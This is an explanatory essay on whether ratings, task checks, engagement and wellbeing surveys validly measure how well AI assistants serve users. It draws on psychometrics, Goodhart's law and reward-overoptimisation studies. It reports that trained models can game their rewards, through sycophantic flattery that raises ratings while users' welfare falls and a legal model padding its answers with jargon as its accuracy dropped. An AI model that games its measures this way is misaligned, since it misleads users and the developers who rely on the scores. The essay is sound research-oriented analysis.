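# Construct validity of the outcome measures used to train AI assistants

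## What assistants are trained to maximise, and what it means for a measure to be valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is meant to capture, and nothing else. Psychologists coined the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. They call the hidden quality a construct and the recorded number a measure. Developers of AI assistants face the same problem. They want assistants to serve users well, but training works by increasing a number, and nobody can directly measure how much good a conversation did. They therefore train on a substitute, such as a user's rating, a passed test, a count of return visits or, more rarely, a survey of how users fare later. What an assistant learns depends on how closely the substitute tracks the benefit to users.

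Suppose a user who is unhappy at work asks an assistant whether to resign. The reply is warm and encouraging, and lists reasons for leaving. The user gives it a thumbs-up, asks for a resignation letter and gets a good one, and returns on several evenings to discuss the next steps. A year later the user's savings are gone and the user regrets resigning. If these outcomes were used to train the model, the thumbs-up, the finished letter and the return visits would all count in the reply's favour, and only the regret would count against it. The regret is closest to what the user cared about, but it is weak evidence about a single reply, because the user might have resigned anyway, the job market might have turned, and sound advice sometimes ends badly. To show that the encouragement did harm, developers would have to compare the later outcomes of many users who received it with those of similar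 users who received a different reply. They would also have to wait a year for those outcomes, which is too late for training the model.

### From a rating to a training signal

Developers use ratings such as the thumbs-up to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Few people could specify a good answer to the resignation question, but most can choose between two answers. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. In the first, developers teach a language model to respond to requests. Without this training, a base model only continues text. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then continued with text about gambling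 law and the Gregorian calendar.

Next, the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one or gives each a score. The developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge a response. Finally, the assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

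The reward model is usually a language model too, with one addition that *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes as a scoring head: an output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score *r*, and it makes the chance that a rater picks response A over response B depend on the two scores. In the form that *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, gives it:

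$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(p, y^{+}) - r(p, y^{-})\big)\big]$$

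where *p* is the prompt, *y*⁺ the response that the rater preferred and *y*⁻ the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss; if it puts that response two points behind, the pair adds 2.13. The procedure shifts the scores until they reproduce the raters' choices as well as they can.

The formula limits what a score can mean. It uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A score of 4 doesn't show that a reply is good, only that it is more likely than not to be preferred to one that scores 3. The formula also places all responses on a single scale, so it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And a lead of 0.4 points could mean either that everyone leans slightly towards A or that 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes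 that the same model underlies the Elo ratings of chess players and has several well-documented problems as a basis for learning preferences.

The rater's choice stands in for how well a response serves the user, and the reward model's output stands in for the rater's choice. Lambert accordingly treats reward models as proxies for the true objective. In the resignation case, the rater chooses before the resignation, so even a perfect model of the rater would give a score that reflects the events of the following year only as far as the rater foresaw them.

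RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the rater's preference with a check on the result, such as whether code passes its tests. According to Lambert, preference tuning mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that people find hard to quantify.

### Four families of measure

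Developers can use four kinds of number, including ratings and automatic checks, to train an assistant or choose between versions of it.

| Measure | What goes into the record | Who or what records it | When | Construct it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | A thumbs-up, a score, or a choice between two responses | The user or a paid rater | During the conversation or just after it | Helpfulness of the response |
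| Task completion | A pass or fail on a piece of work | Usually a program; sometimes a person or another model | When the work is finished | Competence at the work the user wanted |
| Engagement | Time spent, messages sent, return visits | The product's logs | Over hours to months | Value of the product to the user |
| Long-term wellbeing | Mood, relationships, skills, progress towards goals | The user, in follow-up surveys; sometimes tests or outside records | Days to years later | How the person's life goes after the interaction |

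The last column lists the assumptions. A resignation letter can pass every check even if the user would have been better off not sending it. A user may keep returning because they find the conversations valuable or because they are too anxious to stop. A wellbeing survey comes closest to measuring how the user's life is going, but it covers only the people who answer it, and most of what affects their answers has nothing to do with an assistant.

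A rating or a passed test applies to one response or one piece of work, so it is clear which output to reinforce in training. If the measure is whether a person returns or has a good year, the developer must work out which of several hundred responses contributed to the result. An assistant may also engage in what researchers call reward hacking, raising any of these numbers in ways that do not serve the purpose for which the developer chose that measure.

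### Reliability and the evidence for validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives nearly the same number. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with the example of measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings converges on the true height. The paper contrasts this with a statistical model for rating teachers that gave an experienced New York teacher 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. No one's teaching changes that much in a year, so the scores could hardly have been measuring its quality.

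A measure can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a rating is *R* = *H* + *B* + *ε*, where *H* is the helpfulness of the response, *B* is a bonus that raters give to flattering replies, and *ε* is random error. Averaging over more raters shrinks *ε* towards zero but leaves *B* unchanged, so it gives a more precise estimate of *H* + *B* rather than of *H* alone.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic text on what a consistent score reflects. It describes several kinds of study. In criterion studies, an investigator compares the test with an independent observation that matters more. If the observation comes later, the study concerns predictive validity, such as whether highly rated replies about careers go with better careers a year later. If it comes at about the same time, the study concerns concurrent validity, as when an experienced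 careers adviser assesses the same replies on the same day. A test has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the subject they represent.

Failures of content validity can mislead a whole field. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the early web search contests at TREC, a programme for evaluating search systems. Links between pages are extremely helpful in web search, but several teams that tried using them concluded that they were at best no help. The teams were misled because the contest's tasks and its standard of relevance did not resemble what people do on the web.

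Criterion studies need someone whose judgement can serve as the criterion. Thomas and colleagues reserve "gold" for assessors who know the topic and needed the information themselves, and rank third parties below them. A paid rater comparing two replies about resigning may neither know the topic nor need the advice. The user needed the advice, but may have known little about living without a salary, and gave the thumbs-up before experiencing it.

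Cronbach and Meehl addressed this situation, in which no available criterion is fully valid. They proposed testing many predictions together and judging a measure by how well the whole pattern of results fits the theory, rather than by any single correlation. They imagine a test that may or may not measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

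They also allow that a measure may become more trusted than the criterion that first justified it. People began with a sense of hot and cold, found that a column of mercury roughly agreed with it, and came to trust the thermometer over the sense because the mercury behaved more regularly. User ratings might similarly serve as a rough first criterion for a later measure of helpfulness, but that measure could replace them only if it showed comparable regularities.

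Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence of validity when the measures have little in common. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on a single scale, where agreement between very similar methods shows reliability and agreement between very different methods shows validity. By this standard, a developer who checks thumbs-up data against grades from a language model trained on earlier thumbs-up data has mostly tested reliability.

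Agreement of this sort is convergent evidence. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant evidence, that a measure does not correlate too highly with measures of other things. They measure several traits by several methods and check whether measures of the same trait by different methods agree better than measures of different traits by the same method. Often they do not. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, but the rating of each trait correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The ratings agreed with one another largely because they shared a method. Raters who score a reply for accuracy, clarity and empathy on one form may likewise give three similar scores that reflect one overall impression. Checking the facts in the reply would provide a second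 method for measuring at least its accuracy.

By 1995 these kinds of study had become separate items on a checklist. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick combined them into a single judgement and added a further kind of evidence, the consequences of using the score. He argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. A thumbs-up can therefore be valid evidence that the user liked a reply without being valid evidence that the reply served them. Bad consequences count against a measure's validity only when they arise from something the measure leaves out or wrongly includes.

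### What a measure misses and what it lets in

Messick calls those two faults construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. A measure has the first when it omits part of the construct, and the second when its scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. In Messick's view, every assessment has both.

The thumbs-up in the resignation case underrepresents helpfulness because it records how the reply read that evening but not whether the reply raised the question of savings. Task completion is a narrower measure still. A test suite shows that a program runs on the cases the suite's author thought of, but not whether the user can understand or maintain the program. Adding raters or test runs of the same kind does not help, because they leave out the same things.

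Irrelevant variance comes in two forms, which Messick illustrates with school examinations. A question can be irrelevantly easy because it contains a giveaway clue, so pupils who spot the clue score too high. It can also be irrelevantly hard, as when a science question is written in convoluted English and poor readers score too low. Sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery without good grounds, works like the giveaway clue, because a reply that echoes the user's leaning can get a thumbs-up without giving any useful advice. A reply that asks about rent and notice periods before offering an opinion may be rated too low because it makes the user do some work.

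Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill at explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Similarly, warmth contaminates a measure of factual accuracy, but some warmth belongs in a measure of how well an assistant supports someone through a hard decision. A developer who removed all of it from the second measure would underrepresent the construct.

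### Must the construct cause the score?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject most of this theory. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Correlations and judgements about use are at most ways of finding out whether a test meets this definition.

Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), argues against defining validity by correlation. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the same distant discharge, but measuring one is not measuring the other. Height and weight correlate at about .80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The thesis also argues against defining a construct by its place in a pattern of correlations, as Cronbach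 and Meehl did, because psychological theories are too loose for any pattern to single out one construct. The same objection applies to defining helpfulness as "whatever goes with thumbs-up and return visits", since that describes charm as well.

Under the causal definition, ratings can measure helpfulness only if it exists as a single property of responses that makes people rate them higher. Helpfulness may instead be a label for a bundle of accuracy, relevance, tone and later benefit. Borsboom discusses a similar bundle, socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. No underlying status causes a person's income, so the total is an index whose components researchers choose by convention and usefulness. If helpfulness is like that, a developer can ask whether a fact-check validly measures accuracy, but can only defend the choice and weighting of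 components in the total score.

Borsboom's definition is also too lenient for training. It makes validity a yes-or-no matter and does not require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores. Under this definition, if helpfulness affects ratings at all, the ratings are valid for helpfulness, even if flattery affects them more. How well they measure helpfulness is a separate, technical question. In training, that question is the main concern, because training raises the score through whichever causes are easiest to exploit. A concept of validity that allows for degrees, and counts the influence of other causes against the measure, suits training better.

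Borsboom and colleagues' insistence on causes is still valuable. They conclude that validation should study how an attribute affects the scores. For assistants, this favours experiments that change only one property of a response, such as its agreement with the user. Causes also matter because a good predictor can be a bad training target. Suppose that return visits predict later wellbeing only because people with settled lives tend to have both. Training an assistant to produce more visits would then not improve anyone's life.

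### The vocabulary reaches machine learning

Computer scientists have traditionally tested a model by how well it predicts data it has not seen. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that this test leaves out the step from the construct to the data, where many harms enter. In their clearest example, software in American hospitals chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Black patients had incurred lower costs for the same needs because they had less access to care, so predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. In one system, only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black.

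Jacobs and Wallach combine the older traditions into seven aspects of validity, including the psychologists' content, convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence and Messick's concern with consequences. Unlike Borsboom, they treat validity as always a matter of degree. They focus on contested constructs such as fairness, which people understand in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A disagreement over two formulas for fairness may look technical when it is really about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want such disagreements made explicit. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied their framework to language models that judge other models' output.

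Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the argument to the training pipeline. They point out that RLHF rests on an unstated measurement model, in which each rater has a preference, the rating task captures it, and pooling the ratings recovers the signal. They accept that this roughly holds where one response is plainly better and raters share an idea of what they are judging. It holds less well where the criterion is a word like "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater may be consistent, so repeating the question would not reveal the problem. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, the property that a measure relates to its construct in the same way across groups. The rater who wants support marks the reply about resigning up,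 while the rater who wants information marks it down. The reward model learns a score somewhere between the two, which measures neither how supportive the reply is nor how informative.

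## Theory: why a measure that tracks welfare before training can stop doing so

A flawed rating can still be a good predictor of users' welfare. Suppose a developer examines a thousand of an assistant's existing replies and finds that users who gave a thumbs-up were, on the whole, better off some months later than users who gave a thumbs-down. The developer can then use the ratings to guess which of those replies helped. But training changes how the assistant writes, in whatever direction raises the rating, so the new replies differ from those the developer checked. The correlation need not hold for them, just as a drug can improve a surrogate outcome, such as a blood test result, without helping patients later.

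A reward model can also predict well and still be a poor target for optimisation. Developers often judge reward models by how accurately they predict raters' choices. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that this accuracy alone does not always show how far training will over-optimise the score, that is, keep raising it after the replies stop improving.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

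The mildest form is regressional Goodhart. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, picking cases with a high measure also picks cases where the noise happened to raise it. Some of the highest-rated replies are good, and others happened to get a generous rater. The goal still improves, but by less than the measure does. Only an exact measure avoids this.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for. Reply length can fail similarly as a measure of quality. Longer replies may be better within the ordinary range because they contain more information, but a reward model that learns "longer is better" will keep rewarding length when the extra text adds no information.

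Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anything, and the grades no longer show who has learned. Similarly, sending reminders to lapsed users can increase return visits without making a product more useful to them, which makes return visits a less reliable sign that users benefit.

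Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. In a story about colonial India that may be legend, officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An assistant would be such a party only if it could plan around the measure to pursue some aim. Noise, unfamiliar territory and broken causal links can make a measure stop tracking welfare without any intent.

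### Quality and flattery: a worked example

Let *q* be the quality of a reply and *s* its flattery, both measured from the assistant's present average, so that a typical reply has *q* = *s* = 0. Before training, the two vary independently from reply to reply, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Users like both, so the rating is *q* + *s*. Flattery misleads them, so their welfare is *q* − *s*. The covariance of rating and welfare is the variance of *q* minus the variance of *s*, and each has a variance equal to the sum of the two:

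$$\rho = \frac{1 - 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.6$$

A developer who found a correlation of 0.6 between ratings and later welfare would have good reason to trust the ratings as a predictor. If *q* and *s* follow normal distributions, a reply that users rate 2 points above average leaves them 1.2 points better off on average. Choosing among existing replies by their ratings therefore helps users, though the average gain in welfare is only 60% of the gain in ratings.

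Now let training change the replies. Suppose it can reach any combination that satisfies

$$q^2 + \frac{s^2}{9} \le 1$$

Training could raise quality alone by 1 point, or flattery alone by 3. Flattery is easy to produce, whereas better advice needs knowledge or reasoning that the model may lack. The rating gain, *q* + *s*, is largest when a small increase in *q* would use up as much of the constraint as the same increase in *s*. This gives 1 = 2λ*q* and 1 = 2λ*s*/9, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint, so *s* = 9*q*. Substituting this into the constraint gives 10*q*² = 1, hence *q* = 0.32 and *s* = 2.85. The rating rises by 3.16 and welfare falls by 2.53.

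The result arises because training can move flattery much further than it used to vary. Before training, flattery varied half as much as quality, so it had little effect on the correlation. But training can move flattery three times as far as it can move quality. Flattery ends up 5.7 of its old standard deviations above average, where the developer had no replies to check. The table shows the effect of changing only how far training can move flattery.

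| Furthest that training can move flattery | *q* | *s* | Change in rating | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 2.85 | +3.16 | −2.53 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | +1.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | +1.12 | +0.67 |

In the last row, training can move the two traits in proportion to their old variation, and welfare rises by exactly 0.6 of the gain in rating. Welfare also doesn't fall if flattery does little damage. With a reach of 3, it falls only if a point of flattery harms the user more than a ninth as much as a point of quality helps. The harm would shrink if users tired of compliments, because the rating would then stop rising long before *s* reached 2.85.

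Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition for training that reweights the replies a base model already produces. Let *g* be any trait of a reply, *r* its reward and β the strength of optimisation. The average of the trait then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]} \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r) \quad \text{for small } \beta$$

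In the example, the covariance with the rating is 0.25 for flattery and 0.75 for welfare, so slightly reweighting replies toward higher ratings would make them more flattering but still leave users better off. Welfare falls only if training leads the model to produce replies that the base model rarely produced.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took quiz questions, added a user's wrong guess, and had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Training with a single reward model can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions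 and less so on others. Quiz questions have known answers, so the proportion of prompts on which agreement scores higher could be quite different for questions such as whether to resign.

### Over-optimisation curves

In the worked example, welfare falls from the first step. Researchers have more often seen the true goal improve for a while and then decline. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small model that shows how this can happen. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and acceptability still correlate at 0.88, because the third output is too rare to affect the figure much. Drawing four outputs and keeping the one with the highest score raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84. With a hundred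 draws, the third output appears in 87% of batches and is chosen whenever it appears, so average acceptability drops to 0.47.

Best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs and keeps the best, is one of two methods used in the classic measurement of this effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised an assistant against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

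They measured how far the assistant had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the new model's replies *y*, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to a reply. It is zero if nothing has changed. With *d* as its square root, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

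Here α sets the initial gain and β the later loss (a different β from Shapira's), and both take different values for each method. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-*n* formula, fitted on values of *n* up to 1,000, correctly predicted the scores for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A larger assistant's gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so it did not over-optimise more.

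Gao and colleagues interpret the shortfall in α as regressional Goodhart and β as mostly extremal. If the proxy's errors were independent noise and everything were normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy's score, so the decline must have another source. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimisation depends heavily on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how common very large errors are. When the tail is long, the highest scores come mainly from errors, and further optimisation can become useless or harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the case in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation remains useful. A developer can't easily tell which case applies, because a sample of ordinary replies contains few extreme errors.

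Later work has confirmed the basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for reply length did not prevent the decline and may have worsened it. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

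Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A developer should therefore let the model drift about as far as log *M*. Stopping earlier wastes data, and going further risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 57.1% for *M* itself, though log *M* did nearly as well. Under this rule, adding data helps slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40%. The rule also held, though slightly less closely,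 when random noise flipped a third of the labels. They did not test a bias that all raters share.

Another result departs from the pattern Gao found. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy was 43 percentage points lower after training, while replies grew by 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon. The decline began early. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, at a KL divergence below 0.01, so the model had barely changed by the usual measure. That set had only 84 examples, so the exact figures are rough, but the early checkpoints show no initial improvement.

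### When more time means more welfare, and when it means less

Engagement raises a further problem, because users may not act on their own considered preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or wants the bowl taken away. In the paper's model of online feeds, the platform tries to promote its users' welfare and fails only because it infers what they want from what they do.

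The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability *p* that the item appeals to the impulsive self, and then the user moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* moreishness. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gains an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *c* that it still wants more. Every item also costs *w*, the value of whatever else the user could have done. The reflective self foresees all this and opens the product only if it expects to gain. The expected number of items in a session and the expected welfare are then

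$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-c} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-w}{1-c} - \frac{p\,w}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants. The second covers the part in which the reflective self is done but the impulsive self keeps going. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, so welfare means welfare by its lights. With *w* = 1, three quite different changes to a product can triple the length of a session:

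| Content | *p* | *c* | *v* | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Drawn out | 0 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

An A/B test that recorded only session length would give the three new versions the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second fault is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant that spreads an answer over six messages has the same fault. Engagement is a good target if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value.

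The platform needs information from outside the session log to tell the cases apart. It can survey users afterwards to see how satisfaction changes with session length. Satisfaction eventually falls for the moreish content in the table, but it rises for the drawn-out content because each message still adds a little. The developer must therefore compare average satisfaction between versions to see the loss from drawn-out content. The platform can also ask users how long they meant to stay, which would show that users of the moreish version wanted two items but consumed six.

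The number of people who visit is another clue. In the model, if *p* rises slightly above 0.8, the reflective self expects a loss and stays away altogether. If a platform keeps increasing *p*, sessions therefore get longer and longer until users suddenly quit, so longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign. Finally, the platform can insert a break. People who are still interested carry on after it, while those who stayed only on impulse tend to leave.

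The model fits assistants imperfectly. It assumes that items do not adapt to the user during a session and that users form no habits, but an assistant adapts to every message. However, a user normally has to write something before the next reply appears, which gives the reflective self a chance to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a forced choice interrupts the impulsive self but that attractive previews can reactivate it. Suggested follow-up questions that need only a tap may have the same effect as these previews.

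### Three remedies and their assumptions

Developers rarely optimise a rating without safeguards. They improve the reward model, limit how far the assistant can drift from the base model, or combine several rewards.

Better reward models help when the errors come from a small model or too little data. Developers can also collect fresh labels as the assistant changes and retrain on them. In Gao and colleagues' formula, *k* rounds of retraining add β*d* log *k* to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to sixteen. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and proposes continually updating the reward model with information from inside the assistant.

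All of this assumes the labels are right. In Gao's experiments they were right by construction, and the paper explicitly leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. Shapira and colleagues still find the preference for agreement when they assume unlimited data and a reward model of unlimited capacity.

The case for limiting drift is that a measure's correlation with welfare should hold near the replies on which someone observed it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee. If rating and welfare correlate at *r* under the base model, then

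$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{welfare}}{\sigma_{\text{welfare}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\,\text{rating}}{\sigma_{\text{rating}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each σ is a standard deviation under the base model and χ² is a measure of drift that penalises formerly rare outputs much more heavily than KL does. With *r* = 0.6, welfare is safe as long as the standardised gain in rating exceeds 0.8 times the square root of the drift. In their language-model experiment, which again used a larger reward model as the true goal, the base model scored 16.4. Optimising the proxy without limits brought the true score down to 9.2, while a well-chosen KL penalty gave 16.8 and a χ² penalty 16.9. Limits prevented the collapse and allowed a small gain.

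The guarantee assumes that the developer knows the measure's correlation with welfare, which requires a study of welfare, and that the limit applies to the right quantity. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could stay close to the base policy in each dose and still drive patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small changes added up. Limits on each reply may likewise miss a gradual change over a long conversation. The developer must also choose how strict the limit should be. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, and they could tell when to stop only because they had the gold score.

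One way to combine rewards is to average several reward models, in the hope that their errors differ. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models with shared pretraining make correlated errors. Models trained on the same ratings will also share the raters' bias, which averaging does not remove.

Developers can instead add a separate term to correct the rating's error. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement with false beliefs that stops training from increasing such agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty requires a detector of this agreement that stays accurate while the model is trained against it, and they warn that any practical detector will have errors that training can exploit. The detector would have to be very good in the worked example, where welfare returns to its starting level only when the penalty cancels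 eight-ninths of the flattery bonus. A penalty that cancels half of the bonus still leaves welfare 1.94 points below that level.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tests audits that occasionally replace the proxy's score with a trusted gold judgement during training, and reports that frequent audits curb the exploitation. An expert may be able to supply that judgement for a fact or a piece of code, but judging the advice to resign would require knowing what happened to the user over the following year.

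## Studies of raters: what a satisfaction rating records

Gao and colleagues could treat their labels as correct because a reward model supplied them, but developers who collect labels from people cannot be sure theirs are correct. Someone who scores a reply 80 out of 100 may be reporting a settled judgement, but the score could also reflect a first impression, the length of the text, or the need to enter something before moving on.

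Much of the evidence comes from one public dataset, PRISM. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM's creators recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in 2023. Each participant described what they wanted from an AI and then held several conversations. Up to four models replied to their opening message, and they rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The models were instructed to keep replies under 50 words.

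### Asking for the same judgement twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM to ask whether a rating reflects a preference at all. They start from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and had replied out of politeness. Later psychologists showed that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, so that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. On this basis Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of rating:

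| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement assembled on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 | 4 |
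| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | 1 |

They would discard or downweight the first type, collect the second more carefully, repair the task behind the third, and train on the fourth.

A single score cannot reveal its type, so their diagnostics compare several scores from one person. The simplest is temporal consistency, the share of repeated items *X* on which rater *a* gives nearly the same score at two times:

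$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1) - r_a(x,t_2)| \le 15\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the scores lie within 15 points of each other and 0 otherwise. Low values suggest non-attitudes. Three other checks change the wording, swap the order of the replies, or compare answers to different questions about the same value. Answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. If they change with the order of the replies, that suggests low effort.

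Existing datasets contain few deliberate repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

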